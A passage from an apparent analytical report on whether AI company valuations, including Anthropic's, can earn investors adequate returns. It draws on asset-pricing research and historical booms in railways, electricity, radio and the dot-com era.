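Even a precise average over those two years wouldn't have measured what investors expected. Suppose a share has a fair expected return of 10% a year, and over two years good news leads investors to raise their forecasts of its profits by half. Its owners earn about 35% a year, but a new buyer can still expect only 10%. Realised returns can also move in the opposite direction from expected ones. If a company pays out the same profit every year and investors lower the return they require from 10% to 8%, its price jumps by a quarter, so existing owners gain while new buyers can expect only 8%. Under Chen's insurance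 argument, this would happen if people became more worried about their jobs.

Part of the gain seems to come from news of this kind. The closely linked companies beat the others by 1.7% in the five days around major model releases. Without the weeks of those releases, the portfolio gained 0.34% a week instead of 0.60%. Borri and colleagues accept that the gain may reflect investors changing their minds about which companies AI would help. But the gain remained after they allowed for the rise in technology and chip shares, so the chip boom doesn't fully explain it.

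The portfolio's weekly returns vary so much that an analyst would need about 40 years of them to tell a true reward of five percentage points a year from zero. The study also provides little direct evidence about Anthropic, which wasn't listed at the time. Retail was the industry most strongly linked to the AI factor.

### What the companies' own spending implies

Wachter and Wachter avoid relying on short return histories by asking what managers must believe to spend as much as they do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. If their equipment lasts about four years, they owned roughly $620 billion of it. For 2024 to 2027, the paper puts their total investment at $2.45 trillion, including an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027.

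The model assumes that companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, and that their investments at least break even. Under these assumptions, productivity must have risen about 2.7-fold. Replacing worn-out old equipment costs $155 billion, expanding the stock 2.7-fold costs about $1.05 trillion, and replacing what wears out of the larger stock over three years costs $1.25 trillion, for a total of about $2.5 trillion.

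The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The last column of the table gives the extra return over a safe bond that investors would require to hold a claim on the whole economy's consumption.

| Outcome | Probability | Output added by 2030 | AI's share of output | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom, for comparison | | | 3% | 0.39 points |
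| No further jump | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0.42 points |
| One further jump | 50% | 20% | 19% | 0.55 points |
| Two further jumps | 25% | 58% | 39% | 1.00 points |
| AI becomes almost the whole economy | | | 100% | 3.53 points |

The paper's summary gives a rise of about three points in the equity premium, but that figure applies only to the last row, an economy that AI has almost entirely taken over. For 2030, the increase is between 0.03 and 0.6 points. An AI share would need a larger increase than the economy as a whole, because its profits depend more on the jumps.

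The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. The model's premium without AI is 0.39 points, far below the five points that Wachter and Wachter assume elsewhere in the paper, so the theory doesn't explain the ordinary reward for owning shares either. (A claim on consumption is safer than a share, which accounts for some of the gap.)

The method also assumes that managers' expectations are right. Companies might be spending too much because each expects to win the market, and Wachter and Wachter note that this kind of optimism has led to wasted investment before. They add that managers can also be too cautious, and that their own estimates are lower than some AI executives' predictions. That is true, but those executives have a reason to make high predictions because they need investors' money.

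### Faster growth and higher interest rates

An AI boom would also raise the risk-free part of the discount rate. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that this holds in all the standard models. The risk of extinction has the same effect, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

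In a common economic model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate of consumption. If impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of the world economy above 30% a year. Consumption growth of 30% would mean a real rate of 31%, and a safe payment of $100 in ten years would then be worth about $7 today instead of $74. As evidence for the link between growth and real rates, they use surveys of forecasters in 89 countries and data on inflation-protected bonds in four countries, where higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next few decades.

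This means faster growth can hurt shareholders. Suppose AI doubles Anthropic's profits from 2036 onwards but also raises the discount rate from 10% to 15%. The company's value then falls from $1.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Chow and colleagues conclude that faster growth could raise or lower share prices, depending on how strongly interest rates respond to it.

In a 2023 post, Chow and colleagues argued that low long-term real rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. According to DoubleLine, the 30-year real yield rose by 1.07 points between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2026. On the assumptions in the table of discount rates, adding one point to the discount rate lowers Anthropic's value by about a fifth. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) adds that higher yields give shareholders an increasingly attractive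 way to lock in their gains.

Expectations of AI growth probably didn't cause most of the rise in real yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after President Trump's tariff announcement and after the start of the war with Iran. DoubleLine attributes the rise to government debt, ageing populations and defence spending as well as investment in AI.

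Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI*, found that long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell after major AI model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite if releases make investors more optimistic about growth. The fall fits Chen's household better, because people who fear for their income save more. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, also expects such precautionary saving to hold rates down for some years, even if AI eventually speeds up growth. Yields could also fall because better growth prospects make investors less worried about government debt. So lower yields don't show that investors expect AI to fail.

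### High prices relative to earnings

Cochrane found that high prices in the American market tended to be followed by low returns. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026) argue in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios* that a high price relative to earnings, a common warning sign, has become less reliable.

Shareholders can spend only a company's free cash flow, which is the cash left after it has invested. Suppose two companies each earn $10 a year and grow by 3% a year. The first has to reinvest $6 to grow at that rate and pays out $4, while the second reinvests $2 and pays out $8. At a discount rate of 7%, the first is worth $100 and the second $200. The second therefore costs 20 times its earnings and the first 10 times, but an investor who buys either at that price earns 7% a year.

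Atkeson and colleagues think American companies as a whole have become more like the one that reinvests $2. Workers' share of what companies produce has fallen by about eight percentage points since the early 1980s, and investment has been weak, so owners receive more cash. Between 1952 and 2025, yearly earnings fell from 9.5% to 4.6% of companies' total value, while free cash flow stayed near 3.6%, according to CXO Advisory's *Permanently Lower Stock Market Earnings Yield?*. On this view, today's high price-to-earnings ratios don't by themselves predict poor returns.

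Their argument also affects Wachter and Wachter's forecast for the years after 2030. To estimate the chance of further AI jumps, Wachter and Wachter took a required real return of about 8%, subtracted the 1.06% that large American companies pay in dividends, and concluded that investors expect real growth of about 7% a year. That implies a 4% yearly chance of a jump. But companies also return cash by buying back shares. With a cash yield of 3.6%, counting both dividends and buybacks, the implied growth is only 4.4% and the yearly chance of a jump about 2.6%. The true figures are probably in between, because the cash yield has fallen sharply since 2023.

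*From price-to-earnings to “free cash flow”* (Horwich, 2026) reports Heathcote's observation that this fall coincides with the surge of investment in AI data centres. The yield was still close to its average since the Second World War, which supports a calm view of the market as a whole but not of AI companies. Atkeson and colleagues explain high prices by the growing amount of cash that companies pay out while investing little, whereas AI companies are investing heavily and paying out little. Anthropic would still have to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing before its owners received the kind of cash that justifies prices in the rest of the market.

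## What the railway, electricity and radio booms paid investors

AI companies are spending heavily now in the hope of large profits in the 2030s. British railway companies made the same bet in the 1840s, American ones after the Civil War, and electricity and radio companies in the 1920s. These technologies changed daily life about as much as their admirers had hoped, but most people who bought the shares near the top of each boom earned poor returns.

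### What British railway investors expected

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and some of the older lines were very profitable. The Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in 1830, had paid its shareholders 9–10% a year since 1835, while safe government debt paid about 3%.

A new line needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. It approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Construction followed a year or more later and took up 5.7% of national income in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848, according to Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015). In 1847, £44 million went into railways, when the national government's whole budget was £50 million. Almost all the money came from private individuals,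 including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

Odlyzko estimates what these investors were implicitly counting on:

| | 1845 | Expected by about 1850–52 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway | 2,400 | 20,000–30,000 | About 6,100 (1850) |
| Yearly revenue | £6 million | £60 million | £15 million (1852) |
| Revenue as a share of national income | Over 1% | Over 10% | About 3% |

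A rough calculation in the style of a reverse discounted cash flow gives the same £60 million. At £30,000 a mile, a network of 20,000 miles would have cost £600 million. A 6% return on that is £36 million a year, and if running the trains took 40% of revenue, the companies needed £60 million of revenue. Odlyzko thinks investors would have been fairly happy with £30 million, because the companies built a smaller network than the one behind the £60 million estimate and expectations don't have to be met in full, but actual revenue was half that £30 million.

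### How the forecasts went wrong

Railway promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to forecast a line's revenue. They counted the people and goods already moving along the route by coach, wagon and canal. They then usually doubled the number of passengers, because the first railways had attracted at least twice as many as the coaches, and assumed a fare of 2 pence a mile.

This worked surprisingly well in the 1830s. The forecast for the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway assumed that the average passenger would travel 29 miles at 2 pence a mile. The real figures were 23.3 miles and 1.31 pence, so each passenger paid about half the expected amount. But nearly twice as many passengers came, and revenue was almost exactly as forecast. (The line cost far more to build than planned, so its dividend was still only a fraction of the expected one.)

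The method failed in the 1840s because promoters were planning many lines at once and several of them counted the same travellers. Suppose 100 people a day travel by coach between two towns, and four proposed railways could each carry them for part of the way. The traffic taker for each line doubles the 100, so each line expects 200 passengers a day and the four together expect 800. If 200 people do travel and the lines share them equally, each line gets 50. Investors would make the same mistake by pricing every AI company as if it will be one of the winners.

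Fares were also falling, to an average of 1.8 pence a mile by 1845 and 1.5 pence by 1848. Running costs were rising, and by 1845 they took about 42% of revenue instead of the 33% that forecasters had assumed. At 1845 fares and costs, a line with the expected traffic would have earned £52 after running costs, instead of £67, on every £100 of forecast revenue.

### What shareholders earned

For *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), Campbell collected weekly share prices and dividends for the railways already running in 1843 and for 22 large companies in other industries.

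| Index (January 1843 = 1,000) | 8 August 1845 | End of 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, price only | 1,717 | 734 |
| Railways, with dividends | 1,898 | 1,067 |
| Other companies, price only | 1,158 | 1,126 |

An investor who bought established railways before the boom and held them for eight years earned less than 1% a year, including dividends, compared with almost 6% a year on the other companies. An investor who bought railways at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44% by the end of 1850, after dividends.

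These were the better railways, because they already had trains and passengers. The new lines did much worse. In 1849 a committee of inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway, where Charlotte Brontë had her shares, found that the parts approved before the boom were yielding 7%, those approved in 1845 0.6%, and those approved in 1846 less than 0.1%.

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that most of the companies founded during the boom had merged, leased out their lines or closed by the end of the 1840s. Investors who subscribed for new shares and sold them soon after trading began did best.

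Shareholders could not recover their losses by waiting. Railway dividends fell from 7% of the capital invested in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850 and never came close to 7% again. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) estimates the return on capital at 5.1% in the early 1870s and 4.3% in the early 1890s. From the mid-1870s this was generally less than investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk, and after 1897 shareholders earned little or nothing above inflation.

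The enthusiasts were right about the technology, however. Britain's railway network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range that investors had expected it to have by 1850. Revenue reached £109 million in 1905. But at a discount rate of 5%, a profit that arrives 25 years late is worth only 30% of what the buyer paid for it, and the companies had to invest much more before it arrived.

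### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko calls the railway boom a collective hallucination. The expected revenue would have been as large as all the taxes the country paid, and investors had the figures to work this out with ordinary arithmetic. He therefore treats the episode as proof that a market can be badly wrong for years. *The Economist* and *The Times* warned their readers in 1845, but mostly about where the money for construction would come from. Few people asked how many passengers the lines would carry once they opened.

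Campbell and Turner dispute the usual view that railway investors were foolish amateurs. In the subscription lists they studied for new railways, women and clergymen, who are often portrayed as naive investors, supplied about 1% of the money. Merchants supplied 31%, and the richest 1% of subscribers also supplied 31%. Directors of existing railways put in 15%, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had thought the new lines were worthless. This is good evidence that the investors were experienced, but it doesn't show that they were right, because experienced people who all rely on the same forecasting method will make the same mistake.

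Campbell's evidence on prices is a stronger challenge to Odlyzko. He compared the prices of railways and other companies, relative to their dividends, in each of 417 weeks, and railways looked too expensive in 80 of them. When he accounted for each company's actual dividend growth over the next two years, the overpricing disappeared. When he used six years of growth instead, railways looked too expensive in 41 weeks. Investors had forecast dividends well for the next two years but badly after that, which Campbell calls myopic rationality.

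But dividends over the next two years were only about 7% of a railway's price in 1845. The other 93% depended on later years, for which the forecasts were wrong. Campbell's test also covers only companies that were already paying dividends, while most of the new money went into lines that didn't exist yet.

His best argument is that investors reacted to the threat of too many railways almost two years before it reduced their income. In early 1845 nobody knew how many lines Parliament would approve. By one estimate, promoters were pushing 1,263 new projects that autumn. Share prices fell sharply in October, as the scale became clear and news came of a potato blight and a bad harvest, but dividends kept rising until July 1847.

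Odlyzko can reply that construction went on regardless. It did so partly because shareholders were legally obliged to keep funding it. A buyer typically paid a 10% deposit and promised the rest in instalments as construction proceeded. If investors came to expect that a £50 share would be worth £55 once fully paid, a £5 deposit doubled in value. If they expected £45, the deposit was worth nothing and the buyer still owed £45. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these shares made the boom bigger, since people could back many schemes at once, and that the later demands for cash pushed prices down.

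Odlyzko seems right that the plans could not all succeed. Campbell also seems right that an investor looking at one company in the spring of 1845 had little reason to expect disaster, because the mistake was visible only to somebody who added up all the plans.

### Why the companies kept building

Existing railway companies built many of the worst new lines. In their study of railway managers, Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies would have earned more if none had expanded, but if one held back, a rival would build the line and take its passengers.

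They tested this by working out the shortest route between every pair of stations. In 1843, 67% of stretches of line had no competing route, but by 1850 only 18% of those stretches still had none. The established companies would have faced even more competition if they had not expanded. In 1850 the larger companies also earned better returns than the smaller ones.

Shareholders as a group still did badly. Between 1843 and 1850 the average established company's profit per mile fell from £1,811 to £1,231. Over the decade passenger numbers rose by 180% but passenger revenue rose by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less.

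Mitchell and colleagues cite an estimate that British railways returned 15–20% a year to society between 1830 and 1870, counting both the owners' profits and the users' savings. If the owners earned about 5%, users got two thirds or more of the benefit. Little of the owners' part was excess profit, because British shares in general returned about the same. *Before the Cult of Equity* (Campbell, Grossman and Turner, 2019) puts their average return at about 5% a year from 1829 to 1929, nearly all of it from dividends.

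### American railways

American railway companies overbuilt on a larger scale. The country had about 35,000 miles of track in 1865 and more than 160,000 in 1890. Over 70,000 of those miles were built in the 1880s alone, many of them alongside an existing line or through places with few customers.

The companies had borrowed much of the money, so they owed interest whether or not the trains were full. After a financial panic in 1893, railways that operated about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, in which a court takes control of a company that can't pay its debts. When bankers reorganised these companies, lenders usually had to accept less interest, and shareholders often had to pay in more money to keep a stake. The Northern Pacific failed in 1875 and again in 1893.

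Farmers and manufacturers did much better. The average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell from about 1.9 cents in 1870 to 0.7 cents in 1900. A general fall in prices explains more than half of that drop, but freight still became about a third cheaper relative to other goods. Landowners gained too. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016), Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated that without railways, American farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890.

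Overbuilding is only one possible explanation for falling railway shares. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that prices fall when the whole economy adopts a technology, because investors can then no longer diversify away its risk. They found a pattern that fits this in American railway shares before the Civil War. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, looked for the same pattern in Britain in the 1840s and found little evidence of it. Dividends there fell by more than half, which is a simpler explanation and enough to account for the fall in shares.

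### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

Electricity and radio had a place in the 1920s stock market like the one AI has today. The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to two thirds in 1930. Sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to more than $800 million in 1929.

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, paid no dividend on its ordinary shares during the boom. The shares reached about $115 in 1929 and fell 98% to $2.50 in 1932. The proportion of American homes with a radio still roughly doubled during the 1930s, to about 80%, and RCA kept its leading position and later became a leader in television. An investor who bought at the 1929 peak had therefore picked the right technology and company, but the shares did not return to the price she paid until the 1960s.

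Electrical utilities were steadier businesses, but their shares fell almost as far. The Dow Jones Utility Average, an index of their share prices, peaked at about 145 in September 1929, fell below 17 in 1932 and was about 11 in 1942. It did not pass its 1929 peak until the mid-1960s. The index leaves out dividends, which were substantial, so long-term owners did better than these figures suggest. Americans used more electricity in 1935 than in 1929, so weak demand hardly explains the fall.

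Much of the damage came from debt. Holding companies owned the local utilities and financed themselves largely with bonds. Suppose a holding company bought $100 million of utility shares with $80 million of bonds at 5% and $20 million from its own shareholders. If the utilities pay it $6 million a year, $4 million goes to the bondholders and the remaining $2 million gives the shareholders a 10% return. If the payments fall by a third, the shareholders get nothing. Some groups stacked several such companies on top of each other, which multiplied the effect. In 1935 Congress passed a law that forced the largest groups to simplify or break up.

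Investors in the 1920s had some ability to judge new technology. Nicholas (2008, *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*) studied how the stock market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they paid more for better inventions. Innovation was therefore an important cause of the rise in share prices before 1929. The crash did not lower the value of patents much relative to that of buildings and machines.

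This is encouraging for AI bulls because it suggests that investors can recognise important inventions during a boom. But it compares patents only with a company's other assets, and in 1929 both may have been overpriced. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, by Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, used more than a million patents to compare prices with later results. It found that during bubbles, an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified.

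They also found that the share prices of competitors barely moved, although the innovation reduced their profits. An index fund that owns both AI developers and the companies that AI will hurt could therefore be paying too much for both.

A new technology can also lower the share prices of existing companies. In 1973 and 1974, the total value of the American stock market fell from more than a year's national income to less than half a year's. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001), the economists Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic argue that prices fell because investors realised that computers would make existing companies obsolete, while the companies that would profit from computers were not yet on the stock market. Prices recovered only in the 1980s and 1990s, as new companies listed. The price of oil also quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so computers may explain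 only part of the fall. If the theory is right, investors who buy the whole market can lose money because of a technology that later makes other people rich.

### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is the railway managers' dilemma, which AI developers now face in competing for computing capacity. A developer that buys too little falls behind, but if they all buy a lot, prices fall and customers benefit. AI prices are falling far faster than railway fares did. Fares dropped by a quarter between the forecasts of the 1830s and 1848, while the cost of a given level of AI performance has recently been falling about 13-fold a year. The Edinburgh and Glasgow could make up for a low fare by carrying twice as many passengers. An AI developer whose price falls 13-fold has to sell 13 times as much to keep the same revenue, unless customers move on to its better models.

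The largest difference from the AI boom is how long the assets last. British trains were still using many of the Victorian tunnels and embankments after 1950. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years. An investor who spends $100 on an asset that lasts forever needs $10 a year from it to earn 10% a year. If the asset lasts four years, she needs about $32 a year.

A delay in demand makes the gap much wider. If no customers come for the first three years, the owner of the permanent asset has to earn $13 a year from then on, while the owner of the chips has to earn $146 in the chips' one remaining year. Railways lasted long enough for demand to catch up, and even so their first shareholders did badly. Data centre buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but most of the money goes into the chips.

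Short-lived assets also have one advantage for investors. Surplus railway lines held down returns for decades, because a company that had already built a line would keep running trains on it for any fare above the cost of running them. Chips wear out much sooner, so if AI companies build too much and then stop buying, most of the excess will be gone within about four years and the surviving companies can charge more. Investors who buy after a crash may therefore have better prospects than those who bought British railways in 1850, but those who buy before it would still take the loss.

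Subscribers to a new British railway could be made to pay further instalments, whereas Anthropic's shareholders have limited liability and can't be made to pay for its compute commitments.

### The booms that nobody remembers

These booms are famous because they ended in a crash. Writers give less attention to booms that didn't, so a list of well-known booms exaggerates how often investors lose.

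Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, estimates that it took up as large a share of national income as $2 trillion would in the United States today. Share prices collapsed in 1837, which seemed to prove the sceptics right, but once the lines opened, traffic was as strong as forecast and the investment paid off. Researchers hardly ever mention this earlier mania. Odlyzko thinks its success helped cause the disaster of the 1840s, because investors had learned that selling in a crash meant missing the profits.

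The bias doesn't always make booms look worse than they were. A third British railway mania, in the 1860s, added about as much track as the one in the 1840s and also ended in a crash, but Odlyzko (2022) calls it little known in *The railway mania of the 1860s*. A fairer sample would start with inventions instead of crashes. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* does this with 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000.

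The success of the 1830s railways also shows that AI investors need companies with large markets and little competition. Those railways connected the largest cities first, and few had a competitor. The lines of the 1840s mostly went to smaller places or duplicated existing routes.

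## What the internet and telecoms boom paid investors

The Nasdaq Composite is an index of the shares on the exchange where most young American technology companies list. It closed above 1,000 for the first time in July 1995, peaked at 5,048 on 10 March 2000 and fell 78% to 1,114 by 9 October 2002, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. It didn't set a new record until 23 April 2015. The wider American market lost nearly half its value in the same crash but recovered within seven years, according to Kiplinger's *3 Lessons for Investors From the Tech Bubble* (2015).

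The internet, like the railways, became about as important as its admirers had predicted. In 2000, economists published estimates of the profits needed to justify the prices of internet shares, and we can now compare those estimates with what happened.

### Cables for a false forecast

Much of the money went into the long-distance cables and equipment that carry internet traffic. Telecoms made up an even larger share of the American economy than internet companies did, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to new technology and new regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

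In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a popular but badly wrong estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the estimate to UUNET, a network operator owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. Doubling every 100 days would increase traffic more than 12-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years. In fact, traffic was roughly doubling each year, which is an 8-fold increase over three years.

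The new cables therefore filled far more slowly than their owners expected. Long-distance carriers spent more on selling and cut their prices sharply to win customers, according to the Richmond Fed, but the extra traffic didn't bring in enough to cover their running costs and debts. Telecoms companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion. Noam (2006) reports that their shares lost $4 trillion in value and that their capital investment halved.

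Economists disagree about how much the carriers overbuilt. Carriers often swapped or leased capacity on each other's routes, so if four of them count the same 1,000-mile cable as their own, the industry appears to have 4,000 miles. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* counted only the miles that each company owned and found no excess building. That is a fair correction to the mileage figures, but carriers could still have had too much capacity, because a cable contains many fibres and its owner can have too few customers to use most of them.

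### What the prices required

Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, applied a version of the reverse discounted cash flow to 400 internet companies at their February 2000 prices. Together the companies made up 6% of the American stock market's value and were losing money, so Ofek and Richardson assumed each group would earn the profit margin of an established industry. The 50 online retailers, for example, had sales of $4.5 billion and a market value of $72.7 billion. At an ordinary retailer's margin of 1.9%, they would have earned $85 million, so their market value was 856 times that profit. The multiple for all 400 companies was 605.

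If investors ten years later paid 20 times profit, which was high by historical standards, profits had to grow by 40.6% a year just to justify an unchanged price. For buyers to earn 16% a year, profits had to grow by 63.1% a year. Between 1951 and 1998, only the best 2% of American companies increased their profits by more than 31.3% a year over a decade. A new industry can grow faster than that because it starts from almost nothing, but these 400 companies had to average about twice that rate for buyers to earn 16%.

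Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar calculation for the largest technology companies in the Wall Street Journal article *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000), published four days after the Nasdaq's peak. Nine of the 33 companies worth more than $85 billion were trading at over 100 times profit. Siegel assumed that their profits would grow as fast as analysts expected for ten years, and that buyers wanted a return of 15% a year. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was trading at 148 times its profit. If its profit grew by 29.5% a year and its price by 15%, it would still be trading at 41 times its profit after ten years. Siegel wrote that no large company's later results had ever justified a price near 100 times profit.

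Yahoo, a web portal, traded at 623 times profit when Siegel wrote, and analysts expected its profit to grow by 56% a year. A year later its share price had fallen by 92%, but it still traded at about 136 times profit, according to Knowledge at Wharton (2001). If profit had not changed, it would have traded at about 50 times profit, so Yahoo's profit must have fallen by almost two thirds.

In *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (2000), Schwartz and Moon valued Amazon at the end of 1999 as a kind of option, so more uncertainty about growth made its shares more valuable. They simulated 100,000 possible futures in which sales growth started at 11% a quarter and tended towards 1.5%, and Amazon kept 6 cents of each extra dollar of sales before tax. Amazon went bankrupt in 27.9% of the simulations. The average value was $12.42 a share, while the market price was about $76. Amazon would have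 had to keep 30 cents of each extra dollar to justify the market price. Doubling the uncertainty about growth would also have justified it, but the simulated share price would then have been almost twice as volatile as the real one.

The last estimate applies the formula from earlier in the report to the ten largest technology companies, which were worth $2.4 trillion in March 2000 (Zweig 2010, *When the Bubble Burst*). At a 10% discount rate and a terminal multiple of 20, they needed a yearly profit of $311 billion by 2010 to justify that value. Technology companies together earned $608 billion over the decade. Even if the owners of those ten had received all of it, the required yearly profit would have been about $260 billion.

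| What investors bought | What the price required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Online retailers, February 2000 | Profit growth of 60% a year for ten years | American online retail sales grew about 20% a year |
| Cisco, March 2000 | Profit growth of 34% a year for ten years | Sales grew 9.9% a year |
| Amazon, December 1999 | A pre-tax margin of 30% | Just under 5% in 2009 |
| Ten largest technology companies, March 2000 | $260 billion of yearly profit by 2010 | $93 billion in 2009 for all technology companies in the S&P 500 |

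The required growth rates in the table also assume a 10% return and a multiple of 20. The recession lowered profits in 2009, but not enough to explain a gap of almost two thirds.

### Buying the wrong company

Rekenthaler's *Should You Buy and Hold an Artificial Intelligence Portfolio?* follows 35 companies from an early internet index, starting in March 1999, or when the company listed if that was later, and ending in February 2024. Of these, 25 (71%) lost investors money, compared with about half of all American shares over their lifetimes. The list dates from January 2001, so it probably leaves out some companies that had already failed, and the full record may be worse.

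Some large, established companies also lost most of their value. The telecoms equipment makers Nortel and Lucent were each worth more than $280 billion at their peaks. Nortel went bankrupt, and Lucent became part of a French company that was worth $10 billion in 2015. JDS Uniphase, which made parts for optical networks, lost 99% of its value over the decade, according to InternetNews' *Tech Investors Bid Adieu to Lost Decade*. All three sold real products, but they depended on carriers that had already bought too much equipment.

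### Paying too much for a good company

Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon all survived and grew, but buyers at the peak waited between 10 and 26 years to get their money back.

| Company | Highest close of the boom | Date the price passed it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $80.06, March 2000 | December 2025 | Almost 26 years |
| Microsoft | $59.56, December 1999 | October 2016 | Almost 17 years |
| Amazon | $106.69, December 1999 | October 2009 | Almost 10 years |

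Analysts had expected Cisco's sales to grow by more than 35% a year for two years after the peak. Instead, sales shrank in two of the next three financial years and the shares fell by nearly 90%, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high* (2025). The business recovered well. *What Cisco Teaches Us For Today's 'AI star', Nvidia* (Jeremy Schwartz, 2023) puts its sales growth over the decade after the peak at almost three times that of the market as a whole. By December 2025, its profit had quadrupled since 1999 and its earnings per share had grown eightfold, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025).

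The gap between those two figures comes from Cisco buying back about half its shares. During the boom, the share count had been rising. The Motley Fool's *Cisco's Formidable Challenge* reported in October 2000 that it was growing by more than 5% a year, so earnings per share had to grow much more slowly than revenue.

Discounted at 10% a year, Cisco's share price of December 2025 was worth about $7 in March 2000, and the dividends paid since 2011 add perhaps $3. To earn 10% a year, an investor would therefore have had to buy at about an eighth of the peak price, even though Cisco remained a leader in its industry. The shares recovered partly because of a new boom. By May 2026 they had risen nearly 50% further, to $119.36, as Cisco sold more equipment for AI data centres, according to *Critical infrastructure for the AI era* (Estrada, 2026).

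Microsoft's sales grew by almost 10% a year for two decades, but its share price didn't pass its 1999 closing high until October 2016. Fox Business' *Microsoft Shares Hit All-Time High* (2016) noted that the price had stagnated for nearly 13 years after the crash. The shares then more than doubled by early 2020. Of the 20 largest technology companies in March 2000, Microsoft was the only one to beat the market over the next 20 years. Buying its shares in March 2000 looked like a mistake after 15 years and a good decision after 20, which is a reason to distrust verdicts based on a single end date.

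### Amazon's 95% fall

Amazon's shares reached $113 during the day in late 1999 and fell to $5.51 shortly after the attacks of September 2001. An investor who put in $10,000 at the peak had less than $500 left. Elfenbein (2010), in *Amazon Makes New All-Time High*, calculated that the same investor had gained 57% by November 2010, or about 4% a year. According to Tunguz, Amazon's market value rose about 20-fold in the ten years after October 2009, so someone who bought at the 1999 peak and held for two decades earned roughly 15% a year.

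Few people could have been confident of that in 2001, when Amazon lost $567 million and ended the year with $540 million of cash and short-term investments. It also had cash from bonds it had sold in Europe in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked. It might well have failed to sell them a year later.

Amazon did better than the sceptics' calculations implied. Its sales in 2009 were $24.5 billion, about 60% more than Schwartz and Moon's average forecast and higher than in four fifths of their simulations. Its share price at the end of November 2009 was $135.25 (Elfenbein 2009, *Amazon Hits New High*). An investor who paid about $53 a share at the end of 1999 would have earned 10% a year by then. The market price at the end of 1999 was $76, which was too high but closer to $53 than the $12.42 from the simulations. The market was much less accurate about most other internet companies,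 though, and nobody could be sure in 1999 that Amazon would be the exception.

### Owning the whole sector

The Nasdaq Composite included most of the American companies that investors were excited about, and technology made up 65% of it in 2000. Its levels show how much the date of purchase mattered:

| Bought | Level of the index | Yearly return to April 2015, before dividends |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 1,000 | 8.5% |
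| March 2000 | 5,048 | 0% |
| October 2002 | 1,114 | 12.8% |

Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015) puts the Nasdaq's 2000 peak at 6,908 in 2015 money, so someone who bought at the peak had lost about 2% a year after inflation by 2015. Dividends would have reduced that loss only a little, because they were 0.1% of the index's value in 2000 and 1.3% in 2015.

The index also replaced failed companies with new ones, which helped investors who held it. Rekenthaler tested a fixed basket, with equal amounts invested in the 23 internet companies on his list that traded in March 1999, a year before the peak. When another company bought one of them, he put the proceeds into the American market as a whole. By February 2024 the basket had beaten inflation but not the market, even though it included Amazon. This surprised Rekenthaler, who had expected a few winners like Amazon and eBay to make up for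 the rest.

Suppose the market multiplies an investor's money by 6 over 25 years, or 7.4% a year. If 22 of the 23 equal stakes in a basket become worthless, the remaining one has to multiply by 138 for the basket to match the market. Amazon's gain was well short of that, and the other survivors didn't add enough to make up the difference.

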